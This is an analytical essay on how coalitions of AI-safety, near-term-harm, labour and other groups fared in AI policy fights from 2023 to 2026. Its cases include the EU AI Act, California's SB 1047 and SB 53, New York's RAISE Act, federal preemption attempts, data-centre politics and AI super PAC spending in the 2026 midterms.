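The pause letter of March 2023 set off the two camps' first big public quarrel, but it also called for several measures both wanted: audits, watermarks on synthetic media, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI. The Future of Life Institute's letter asked companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and asked governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

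The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks, and pointed out that they had proposed similar measures. But they thought the letter distracted people from companies that were exploiting workers and concentrating power.

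Nobody built a campaign around the measures both sides supported. No major laboratory paused, and in July 2023 Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

### Parallel lobbying in Europe

Gebru and the Future of Life Institute both wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, for different reasons. The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, and largely ignored these models. In April 2023, about two weeks after the "Stochastic Parrots" reply, Gebru and the AI Now Institute joined other experts in urging the EU to include them. They feared that developers would otherwise leave smaller companies responsible for flaws that only the developers could fix. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for the same change since before ChatGPT's release, mainly because it worried about what more capable models might do.

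The European Parliament added rules for these models in June. In November, however, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the Americans. Consumer organisations, an association of small technology businesses, and scientists worried about catastrophe all argued publicly for binding rules. The association's members didn't want to carry the legal risk for models they had bought from someone else. According to the signalling argument, the association's support should have counted for more than another advocacy group's.

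Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act in December 2023. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, which artists and groups focused on near-term harms had wanted. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them for serious risks and report incidents, which mattered more to groups focused on catastrophic risk.

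Each camp got much of what it had asked for without any joint organisation. But the European Parliament had its own reasons to act, because ChatGPT had made the gap in the Commission's draft embarrassing. The lobbying may have affected the details more than the decision to regulate.

### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its three official sponsors, the organisations that help write and promote a bill, had different backgrounds and concerns. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm feared catastrophe. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, had worked on algorithmic bias before it took up frontier models. The third sponsor was a progressive group concerned with economic power. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which gave people who disliked the AI companies' dominance their own reason to support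 it.

The Service Employees International Union, the actors' union, the National Organization for Women and Musk also supported the bill. Its opponents were just as varied, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms, Nancy Pelosi and academics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that the bill would damage open models and university research.

In August Wiener made concessions, mostly at Anthropic's request. He dropped the plan for a new state agency and limited the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. The sponsors kept supporting the bill, and Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

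| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI and Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse it, but spoke well of it after Newsom signed |
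| Assembly vote | 48 to 16 | 45 to 7 |
| Governor | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 | Signed, 29 September 2025 |

The largest change between SB 1047 and SB 53 was among the companies, which fought SB 53 much less fiercely because it mostly required them to publish promises and keep them. Several of them were already publishing safety plans. The table gives little support to the idea that a wider coalition explains SB 53's different result. SB 1047 won more votes in the Assembly than SB 53 did, so the first campaign did not fail for lack of legislators' support. The advocates' side had not grown much either. Encode and the economic group sponsored both bills, and the service employees' union supported both.

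Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also don't explain why he signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. SB 53 also covers only the largest models.

The governor's expert report probably mattered more. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li and two other scholars to advise the state on frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the next month to follow it. If Newsom had vetoed that bill too, he would have been rejecting the advice of people he had chosen, including Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics.

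The report shaped the narrower text, so their effects are hard to separate, but together they explain the signature better than any change in the alliance. The coalition still deserves some credit, since Newsom might never have commissioned a report if SB 1047 hadn't reached his desk, and Wiener needed allies willing to return after a defeat. Its members also made concessions. Catastrophic risk groups gave up the duty not to release a dangerous model, and CalCompute's supporters got a body to plan it, with no guarantee of money to build it.

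### Parents and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The original text prohibited releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, and technology companies and investors lobbied for changes.

In December more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes. Some had lost children and blamed chatbots or social media. They were unusual allies for a bill about mass casualties, since it would have done little about harms like those their families had suffered. Catastrophic risk groups can't easily supply this kind of support themselves.

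Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to an amendment that brought it close to California's law. The amendment removed the prohibition and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

In both states, large majorities voted for a strong bill, and the governor alone decided how much of it would become law. A New York governor can ask for amendments as a condition of signing, after the legislators have voted. More allies in the legislature would have made little difference at that stage. The campaigns needed people whose opposition would have hurt the governor, and they needed to agree beforehand on which clauses they would fight for.

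### The moratorium on state AI laws

These state campaigns would have achieved little if Congress had overridden their laws. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made some federal broadband money depend on states' compliance with the ban, partly so that the ban would qualify for inclusion in a budget bill.

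Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban on state AI laws in three separate letters. Civil rights organisations, unions, child-safety groups, catastrophic risk groups and Anthropic's chief executive also campaigned against it. Some wanted to protect laws on discrimination or deepfakes, others wanted states to be able to pass laws like the RAISE Act, and many Republicans thought Congress should not stop states from legislating.

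The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where musicians have legal protection against AI imitations of their voices. Days before the vote, she agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. Groups that cared only about those subjects might have accepted the deal, but many objected that the exceptions would not protect a state law if it put an "undue" burden on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban.

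On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. A few Republicans had decided the result, and the margin greatly exaggerates how unpopular the ban was among senators. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban's remaining supporters expected to lose and had little reason to go on record for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

Separate networks, each with its own letter, did most of the campaigning. They came closest to a joint decision when they refused the exceptions. That refusal is also the best evidence from this period that dissimilar allies can stay together even when someone offers a few of them what they want.

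### From a vote to an executive order

A few months after this victory, in November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force against them and cut off some federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such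 as Colorado's.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed each of these steps. He argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, and that only Congress could do what the administration wants. No court had settled the question by late November.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was a rare American law against discrimination by automated systems in general, and near-term harm groups counted it among their main achievements. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, legislators replaced the act with a weaker version based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Polis already had doubts when he signed the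 original act.

But California's and New York's frontier laws were still standing in December. By then, the alliance against preemption had protected the laws catastrophic risk groups cared about better than it had protected Colorado's, which mattered most to their partners. A near-term harm group could reasonably ask why catastrophic risk groups didn't fight as hard for Colorado's law.

### Congress in 2026

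The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June offered catastrophic risk groups a serious trade. Large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and faced fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft.

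Two groups that might have taken this deal turned it down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control, but opposed preemption partly because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

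These refusals are limited evidence that catastrophic risk groups won't sell out their partners, because Steinhauser also thought the draft was too weak on advanced AI. Rejecting a draft that was stronger on advanced AI would have been better evidence of loyalty.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five cosponsors including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI, but Broadband Breakfast notes that they could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

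The two camps have most to gain from working together on those subjects. A state probably could not adopt a wider incident clause, because the clause would impose a new reporting duty on developers. Near-term harm groups would keep much of their separate programme, but the joint programme would have to move to Washington.

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs before the November elections.

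The Democrats then won the election and will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws could be stricter than the federal one but not weaker. This was close to what the critics wanted, since Carson had complained in June that the first draft would turn a floor into a ceiling.

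Their pressure may have moved Trahan, but the election had also made it much easier for a Democrat to ask for the change. It is still only a proposal, and even if Congress passed the bill, Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Somebody would also have to decide when a state law is "more protective", which is easy if the law sets a larger fine but much harder if it requires a different kind of audit. By early December Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a federal law on frontier models.

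### The permitting bill that divided possible allies

Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which affects the AI industry's electricity supply. The act speeds up federal permits for power plants, transmission lines, pipelines and other infrastructure, and makes it harder to challenge those permits in court. It also makes data centres pay all the transmission costs associated with them, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). Its sponsors and critics discuss energy and the environment, and neither group describes it as a bill about state AI laws.

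The Senate passed the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to speed up permitting reviews, on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) lists clean energy developers and oil and gas developers among the bill's supporters. Trump and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also wanted it. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat known for campaigning on climate change, helped write it with Mike Lee, a conservative from Utah. Whitehouse's *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) says the AFL-CIO and the building trades strongly supported it because they expect it to create more than 100,000 jobs, most of them union jobs.

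Environmental groups led the opposition. Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project called the bill a "backroom deal" that would bring more gas plants for data centres. Whitehouse replies that the bill does nothing to help data centres, because local authorities usually approve them, and estimates that it will charge them $35 billion over ten years. Duggan and Whitehouse can both be partly right, because a data centre may need only local approval while the pipeline that fuels its power plant needs a federal permit.

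The NAACP, the country's oldest large civil rights organisation, also opposed the bill (Williams, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*). House Democratic leaders objected that it weakened environmental law and the rights of Native American tribes. The House passed the bill on 1 December by 249 to 176 and sent it to Trump. Forty-six Democrats voted for it and 11 Republicans voted against it (CBS News, 2026, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*). If those 46 Democrats had voted no, the bill would have failed by 203 to 222.

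Organisations that might fight preemption together therefore took opposite sides on electricity. Unions supported the bill and the NAACP opposed it. Josh Hawley, an ally against the moratorium, was one of two Republican senators to vote against the bill. Unions are divided even about the data centres themselves. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes an electricians' local that wants to build them and an office workers' union whose president wants labour to unite against them. An AI alliance that includes unions and environmental groups would do well to leave energy permits out of its programme.

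### Signing together and working together

Joint letters have attracted a wider range of supporters than any of the bills. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a Catholic priest who had advised the Vatican on AI. A short introduction listed concerns about lost jobs, lost freedoms, national security and extinction, so people could sign for different reasons.

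The statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence drew many more kinds of supporters than the 2023 pause letter. Supporters didn't have to define superintelligence, decide how much scientific agreement is enough, or choose between a treaty and an American law. A year later, no government had adopted the prohibition.

A letter in September 2026 asked for much less. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. Few joint demands are smaller, since a group could want to see the document whether it hoped to strengthen the policy or abolish it. Officials could also easily tell what would satisfy the signatories. The letter alone is not evidence that the signatories would agree about the framework's contents.

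The next month, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Candidates will believe such a threat only if the groups can produce volunteers or votes, not just signatures. This one also came only from progressive groups, so Republicans could dismiss it as coming from people who would have opposed them anyway. The Democrats' victory a month later is poor evidence that the threat worked, since Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

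Public appearances, like letters, can mislead people about who supports a policy. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled a bill for a national moratorium on data centres. But Mills Rodrigo reports that her union does not support such a moratorium.

Better evidence of working together is a jointly written draft, staff time, or an offer that one partner refused for another's sake. By that standard, the sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 worked together for two years. The opponents of preemption partly worked together, and the signatories of the big statements mostly have not needed to work together.

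| Campaign | Did a coalition form? | Did it survive a dispute? | Did it get its result? | Did partners keep what they joined for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Mostly within one camp | Not tested | No | No |
| EU general-purpose models, 2023 | No, separate lobbying | Not tested | Yes | Largely |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes, over the August concessions | No | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
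| RAISE Act, 2025 | Loosely, with parents joining late | No clear test | Yes | Partly |
| Against preemption, 2025–26 | Several separate networks | Yes, over Blackburn's exceptions | Yes, in Congress so far | Frontier laws survive, Colorado's is weaker |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Signatures only | Not tested | No | No |
| White House framework letter, 2026 | Signatures only | Not tested | Unclear | Unclear |
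| Progressive groups' demands, 2026 | Among progressives | Not tested | Not yet | Too early |

### Is it easier to block a bill than to write one?

The American cases mostly suggest that coalitions can block a law more easily than they can pass one. Opponents of the federal moratorium on state AI laws stopped it twice in Congress in 2025 without agreeing on what laws the states should pass. The sponsors of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had to accept much weaker texts. A bill also has to get through committees, two chambers and an executive's office, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

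But others besides the two camps can use this advantage. SB 1047's opponents were also an odd mixture, with Pelosi and open-source researchers on the same side as Meta. The bill passed both chambers, but they persuaded the governor to veto it.

The permitting bill is a counterexample to the pattern that unlike allies block laws more easily than they write them. Its opponents, who ranged from environmental groups to Hawley, failed to block it, while its supporters wrote a long and complicated law together even though they disagreed about fossil fuels. But unlike AI groups, the supporters had senior senators from both parties negotiating the text, and the main industries concerned each expected to gain from it. Writing a law with unlike allies may be hard mostly when the affected industry opposes it.

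A blocking coalition also has to keep working for as long as the other side keeps trying. Supporters of preemption lost a vote in July 2025 and then tried a defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits, an agency statement and two new bills. Allies who share only an opponent can turn up for one vote, but following six different attempts takes lawyers and lobbyists who keep coordinating after the first victory. Next year may be harder still, because some of the allies would not want to stop a bill with a federal floor.

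## Money, side deals and other ways coalitions are split

An opponent can break up a coalition without winning the argument about its bill, for example by giving one member something it wants more. Suspicion between partners can do as much damage, and so can a campaign that ties the cause to one political party. All three happened in American AI politics in 2026, though nobody necessarily planned them to divide the two camps.

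### The building trades and the data centres

In September 2026 AI companies and construction unions launched the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that its corporate backers are OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data centre operator that Blackstone owns. The Alliance wants state and local officials to write standards for data centres in 2027, and hopes in return to avoid moratoriums on building them. It is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

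The companies needed the help. In the Alliance's own poll, 67% of Ohioans viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably. The group says opinion reverses once data centres promise low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, but it had an obvious interest in finding that. A local electrician can make such promises more believably than Blackstone can. In April, Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) reported a similar partnership, and Sean McGarvey, the president of the building trades' federation, said it "goes a long way" to have respected local people speaking for a project.

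Union members get work in return, and the Associated Press (2026) found unions scrambling to recruit apprentices. Critics say the work ends when the building is finished. McGarvey disagrees and expects each data centre to need scores or even hundreds of people to maintain and upgrade it.

Other unions expect AI to take work away. The table draws on Nichols and on Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026).

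| Union | What its members stand to gain or lose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical workers, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers, iron workers, insulators | Construction work on data centres | Joined the Alliance |
| Teamsters | Driving jobs, if vehicles drive themselves | Want a human "safety operator" in robotaxis and autonomous trucks |
| United Auto Workers | Factory jobs, if companies use AI to cut staff | Its president rejects using technology to reduce jobs |
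| AFL-CIO, the federation | Has members on both sides | Asks states to restrict AI surveillance of workers and AI decisions on health care |

Unions split over data centers mostly according to whether AI companies want to hire their members or replace them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. That is roughly right, but the truck drivers these companies want to replace are as blue-collar as the electricians they want to hire. Arthur Wheaton, who studies labour at Cornell, told Bomey that unions won't all agree because "One loses, the other might gain."

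The companies funded one side of a split among unions that existed before the Alliance. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) reported that by the start of June, unions were already using their influence on behalf of data centres from California to New Jersey. About a week later, leaders of the AFL-CIO's 65 member unions met and called for significant regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

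It is debatable whether these contracts count as a side payment. The New START deal clearly included one, because senators who cared little about the treaty's limits got a weapons programme. The building trades had never promised to oppose data centres, and construction is their main business. But for a labour alliance that wants protection from AI, the contracts have the same effect as a side payment. They are separate from what the alliance is demanding, and they give five unions a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

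The damage is also harder to see than it was in the Keystone XL dispute, when the Laborers walked out, because this time nobody has to leave. The AFL-CIO can keep its principles on AI while some of its largest members campaign alongside a company that those principles are meant to restrain.

### Why one partner is cheap to detach

Suppose three partners each value a bill at 100, and their alliance raises the bill's chance of passing from 20% to 35%. The alliance is then worth 15 to each partner and 45 to the three together. If that increase depends on all three staying, an opponent can break the alliance by offering one partner something worth slightly more than 15.

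The other two would lose 30 between them, so they would be better off giving up anything less than that to keep their partner. The opponent would then have to offer more than 45. This defence works only if the two have something the third partner wants and hear about the offer in time. The need to hear in time is the best argument for a rule that members must report offers to each other.

The two AI camps can't offer electricians anything comparable to a decade of construction contracts, but they can avoid asking them to give those contracts up. If the camps demand conditions on data centres, such as union labour and limits on what residents pay for power, rather than a moratorium, the building trades could still join them. An AI coalition could also leave data centres out of its programme and ask the same unions to support a clause on injuries at work.

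Some on the left want more than this. Jacobin suggests that public hostility puts construction unions in a good position to demand safety, job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. Stephen Lerner, in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), thinks the labour movement should oppose the projects outright. His plan would require the building trades to refuse work their members are counting on, and Keystone suggests they won't. Jacobin's proposal is more plausible, although a union that has already joined the companies' campaign has less to bargain with than one that is still deciding.

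Legislators can discount what they hear. The electricians would probably endorse a data centre whether or not it was good for the town, so their endorsement is poor evidence that the town would benefit, but much better evidence that organised voters will fight a ban.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A coalition can also break up because its members suspect each other of taking the industry's side. The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists" is the classic account of why such suspicions arise. The title refers to laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could quote the Baptists in public while also having the bootleggers' quiet support.

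Yandle argued that a rule backed by both moral campaigners and firms is more likely to pass and to last. The theory also predicts that the details of such a rule will favour the firms, because firms pay close attention to them while campaigners mostly want the rule to exist. One of Yandle's examples was the American clean air law of 1977, which led regulators to require scrubbers, machines that remove sulphur from smoke, in all new coal plants, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a strict rule, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states kept customers who might otherwise have reduced pollution by buying cleaner coal from the west.

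In AI politics, critics cast catastrophic risk groups as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and it gave another $20 million in July. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). With the July gift included, Anthropic had given a little under 40% of the total.

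Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic (2026) says its donations can pay only for public education and policy work, and can't be used to influence anyone's election. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for the education work, other donors' money is free for elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that one of the super PACs received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

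Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI and its investors as "Big AI". The watchdog calculates that they gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies. Molly White, an independent researcher quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), thinks the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Kayser-Bril makes a similar complaint, that warnings of extinction help AI companies.

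Anthropic's July statement gives these critics some support. In it, Anthropic asks for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and civil penalties, and for government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such rules would be cheaper to follow for a company that already employs many safety researchers than for a newcomer. Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for action against rivals that distil other companies' models. It justifies both on national security grounds, but they would also hold back its foreign competitors.

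The simplest reply is that the Baptists may have been right about drink. Yandle's theory explains why people support a rule, and a rule that raises a company's profits can also prevent deaths. Another reply is that if strict rules reliably protected large AI companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund the campaign for light ones.

SB 53 doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so they don't burden the start-ups that an established company might want to keep out. Critics can answer that Anthropic's real rivals are other large companies, and that most of the models Anthropic released this year turned out to fall below the law's computing threshold.

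### What would count as evidence of sincerity

Anthropic wrote in February that AI companies should serve the public good, "not just their own interests" (Anthropic). A purely self-interested company would publish that too, so the statement can't settle what motivates Anthropic. The company's support for SB 53 can't settle it either. Anthropic already published safety plans, so it might have endorsed the bill out of self-interest or concern for the public.

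Better evidence of a company's motives comes from cases where conscience and profit conflict. Anthropic's proposal to lower the computing threshold is one such case, if the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Anthropic would give stronger evidence by supporting a right for injured people to sue AI developers, or the wider incident clause, which covers reports on chatbot deaths. It would also help if its lobbyists' private requests matched its public ones.

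Some evidence is consistent with both motives. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 that limited the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. A company protecting itself would ask for that, and so would one that doubted the state's ability to judge models. Partners should decide in advance what evidence would change their minds, because afterwards they can interpret almost any corporate decision as support for what they already believe.

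An ally's motive for supporting a clause matters very little once the clause is law. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, whatever its lobbyists intended. Motive matters more during drafting, when a self-interested ally will try to shape the definitions and exemptions in its favor. It matters again when a regulator proposes something stricter, because the ally may then leave the coalition.

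A coalition can guard against this by checking how each clause would affect competition. A lawyer who isn't paid by any AI company should ask which firms the clause would not cover and whose costs it would raise most. The coalition can also publish what its members receive from AI companies, and give those companies no vote. A catastrophic risk group could earn more trust from its partners by publicly supporting a clause that Anthropic opposes. A near-term harm group should find that persuasive because the catastrophic risk group might lose a donor over it.

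### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the largest political network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its main opponent is Public First. Each has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* uses federal filings up to 11 November to add up both groups' spending on the 2026 congressional elections.

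| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big, $19.7 million | Jobs and Democracy, $18.9 million |
| Republican arm | American Mission, $16.3 million | Defending Our Values, $7.9 million |
| Spent supporting candidates | $27.9 million | $25.3 million |
| Spent opposing candidates | $8.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Total | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |

Technology companies' own committees gave campaigns another $2.4 million, including $62,000 from Anthropic's. Later filings could change these figures, and other trackers report different ones. White counts $79 million across 68 seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The totals may differ partly because the trackers include different committees. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham,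 a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, while PaidForPolitics lists $2.3 million from one. These figures exclude state elections, where super PACs on both sides of the debate also spent money, as Chenoweth reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

Much of the federal money went to one primary. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Public First spent $15.0 million supporting him, more than half of its total spending. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, essentially its entire budget for attacks. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's investors spent a lot to replace one advocate of regulation with another. They may have cared more about warning other legislators. Sledge traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry,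 which raised a very large fund before the 2024 elections and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation.

### Two ways to use an election

Public First tries to make AI safeguards a safe position for politicians of either party. If all the money for Bores came from its Democratic arm, that arm spent only about $3.9 million on other candidates, half of what the Republican arm spent. Leading the Future also works with both parties and adapts its advertisements to each. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". PaidForPolitics lists both men among the candidates Leading the Future's two arms supported.

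Populist groups plan instead to make the industry's money so unpopular that accepting it loses votes. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded with money from tech workers, had less than $400,000 in the bank in the middle of the year. But this strategy doesn't need much money, because candidates can attack the industry's own spending. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat Graham, called her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, who beat the Republican senator Jon Husted, called him "the face of data centers".

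Democrats were winning almost everywhere in the midterms, so the results are weak evidence for In These Times' claim, in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, that the industry's money was defeated. In PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, 100% of the general election money from WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, went to the winning side in decided races, compared with 3% of the $345.1 million from the Republicans' SLF PAC. Better advertisements alone would not explain a gap that large.

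A network's success rate in such a year depends mostly on which party it backed. Suppose Democrats win 80% of the close races whatever the AI groups do. If a network puts three-quarters of its money behind Democrats, 65% of its money will go to winners, compared with 35% for a network that puts three-quarters behind Republicans, even though neither changed any result. Safe seats also distort the figures, since a donor can get a perfect record by supporting candidates who were certain to win. Stan notes that Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on such candidates.

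The actual rates were 77% for Public First's side and 69% for the industry's. The first rate covers only $1.1 million of spending and the second $6.8 million, so different results in one or two races could reverse their order. Stan also cites a tally showing that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races.

The networks' own spending is more informative. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. In October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

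If a coalition includes both Public First's allies and the populists, the allies may want a Republican senator's vote for the shared bill while the populists are trying to end that senator's career. If this goes on long enough, voters and legislators will divide on the issue by party, and a catastrophic risk group's Republican contacts will stop answering its calls. The Democrats' victory makes campaigning against Republicans more tempting, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a veto.

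The populists can fairly reply that fear works on politicians of both parties. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, used to promote data centres. In August he halted approvals for new ones, and a few weeks later he said the companies had "dug their own grave". Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, celebrated a large Amazon investment and tightened the rules the next year. Both reversals followed general public anger, and it is hard to tell how much any organised campaign added.

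The coalition could leave elections to its members' separate political arms, since American charities can't support candidates anyway. It could look for a sponsor from each party before publishing a bill. Members could also promise not to attack a legislator's record on AI while that legislator supports the shared text. Populist groups would find that promise hard to accept because it protects some of the people they most want to defeat, so it should probably expire with the bill.

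### Whether the data centre votes were a coalition

On midterm election day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio and seven were in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some Illinois communities backed moratoriums or restrictions, and others answered advisory questions.

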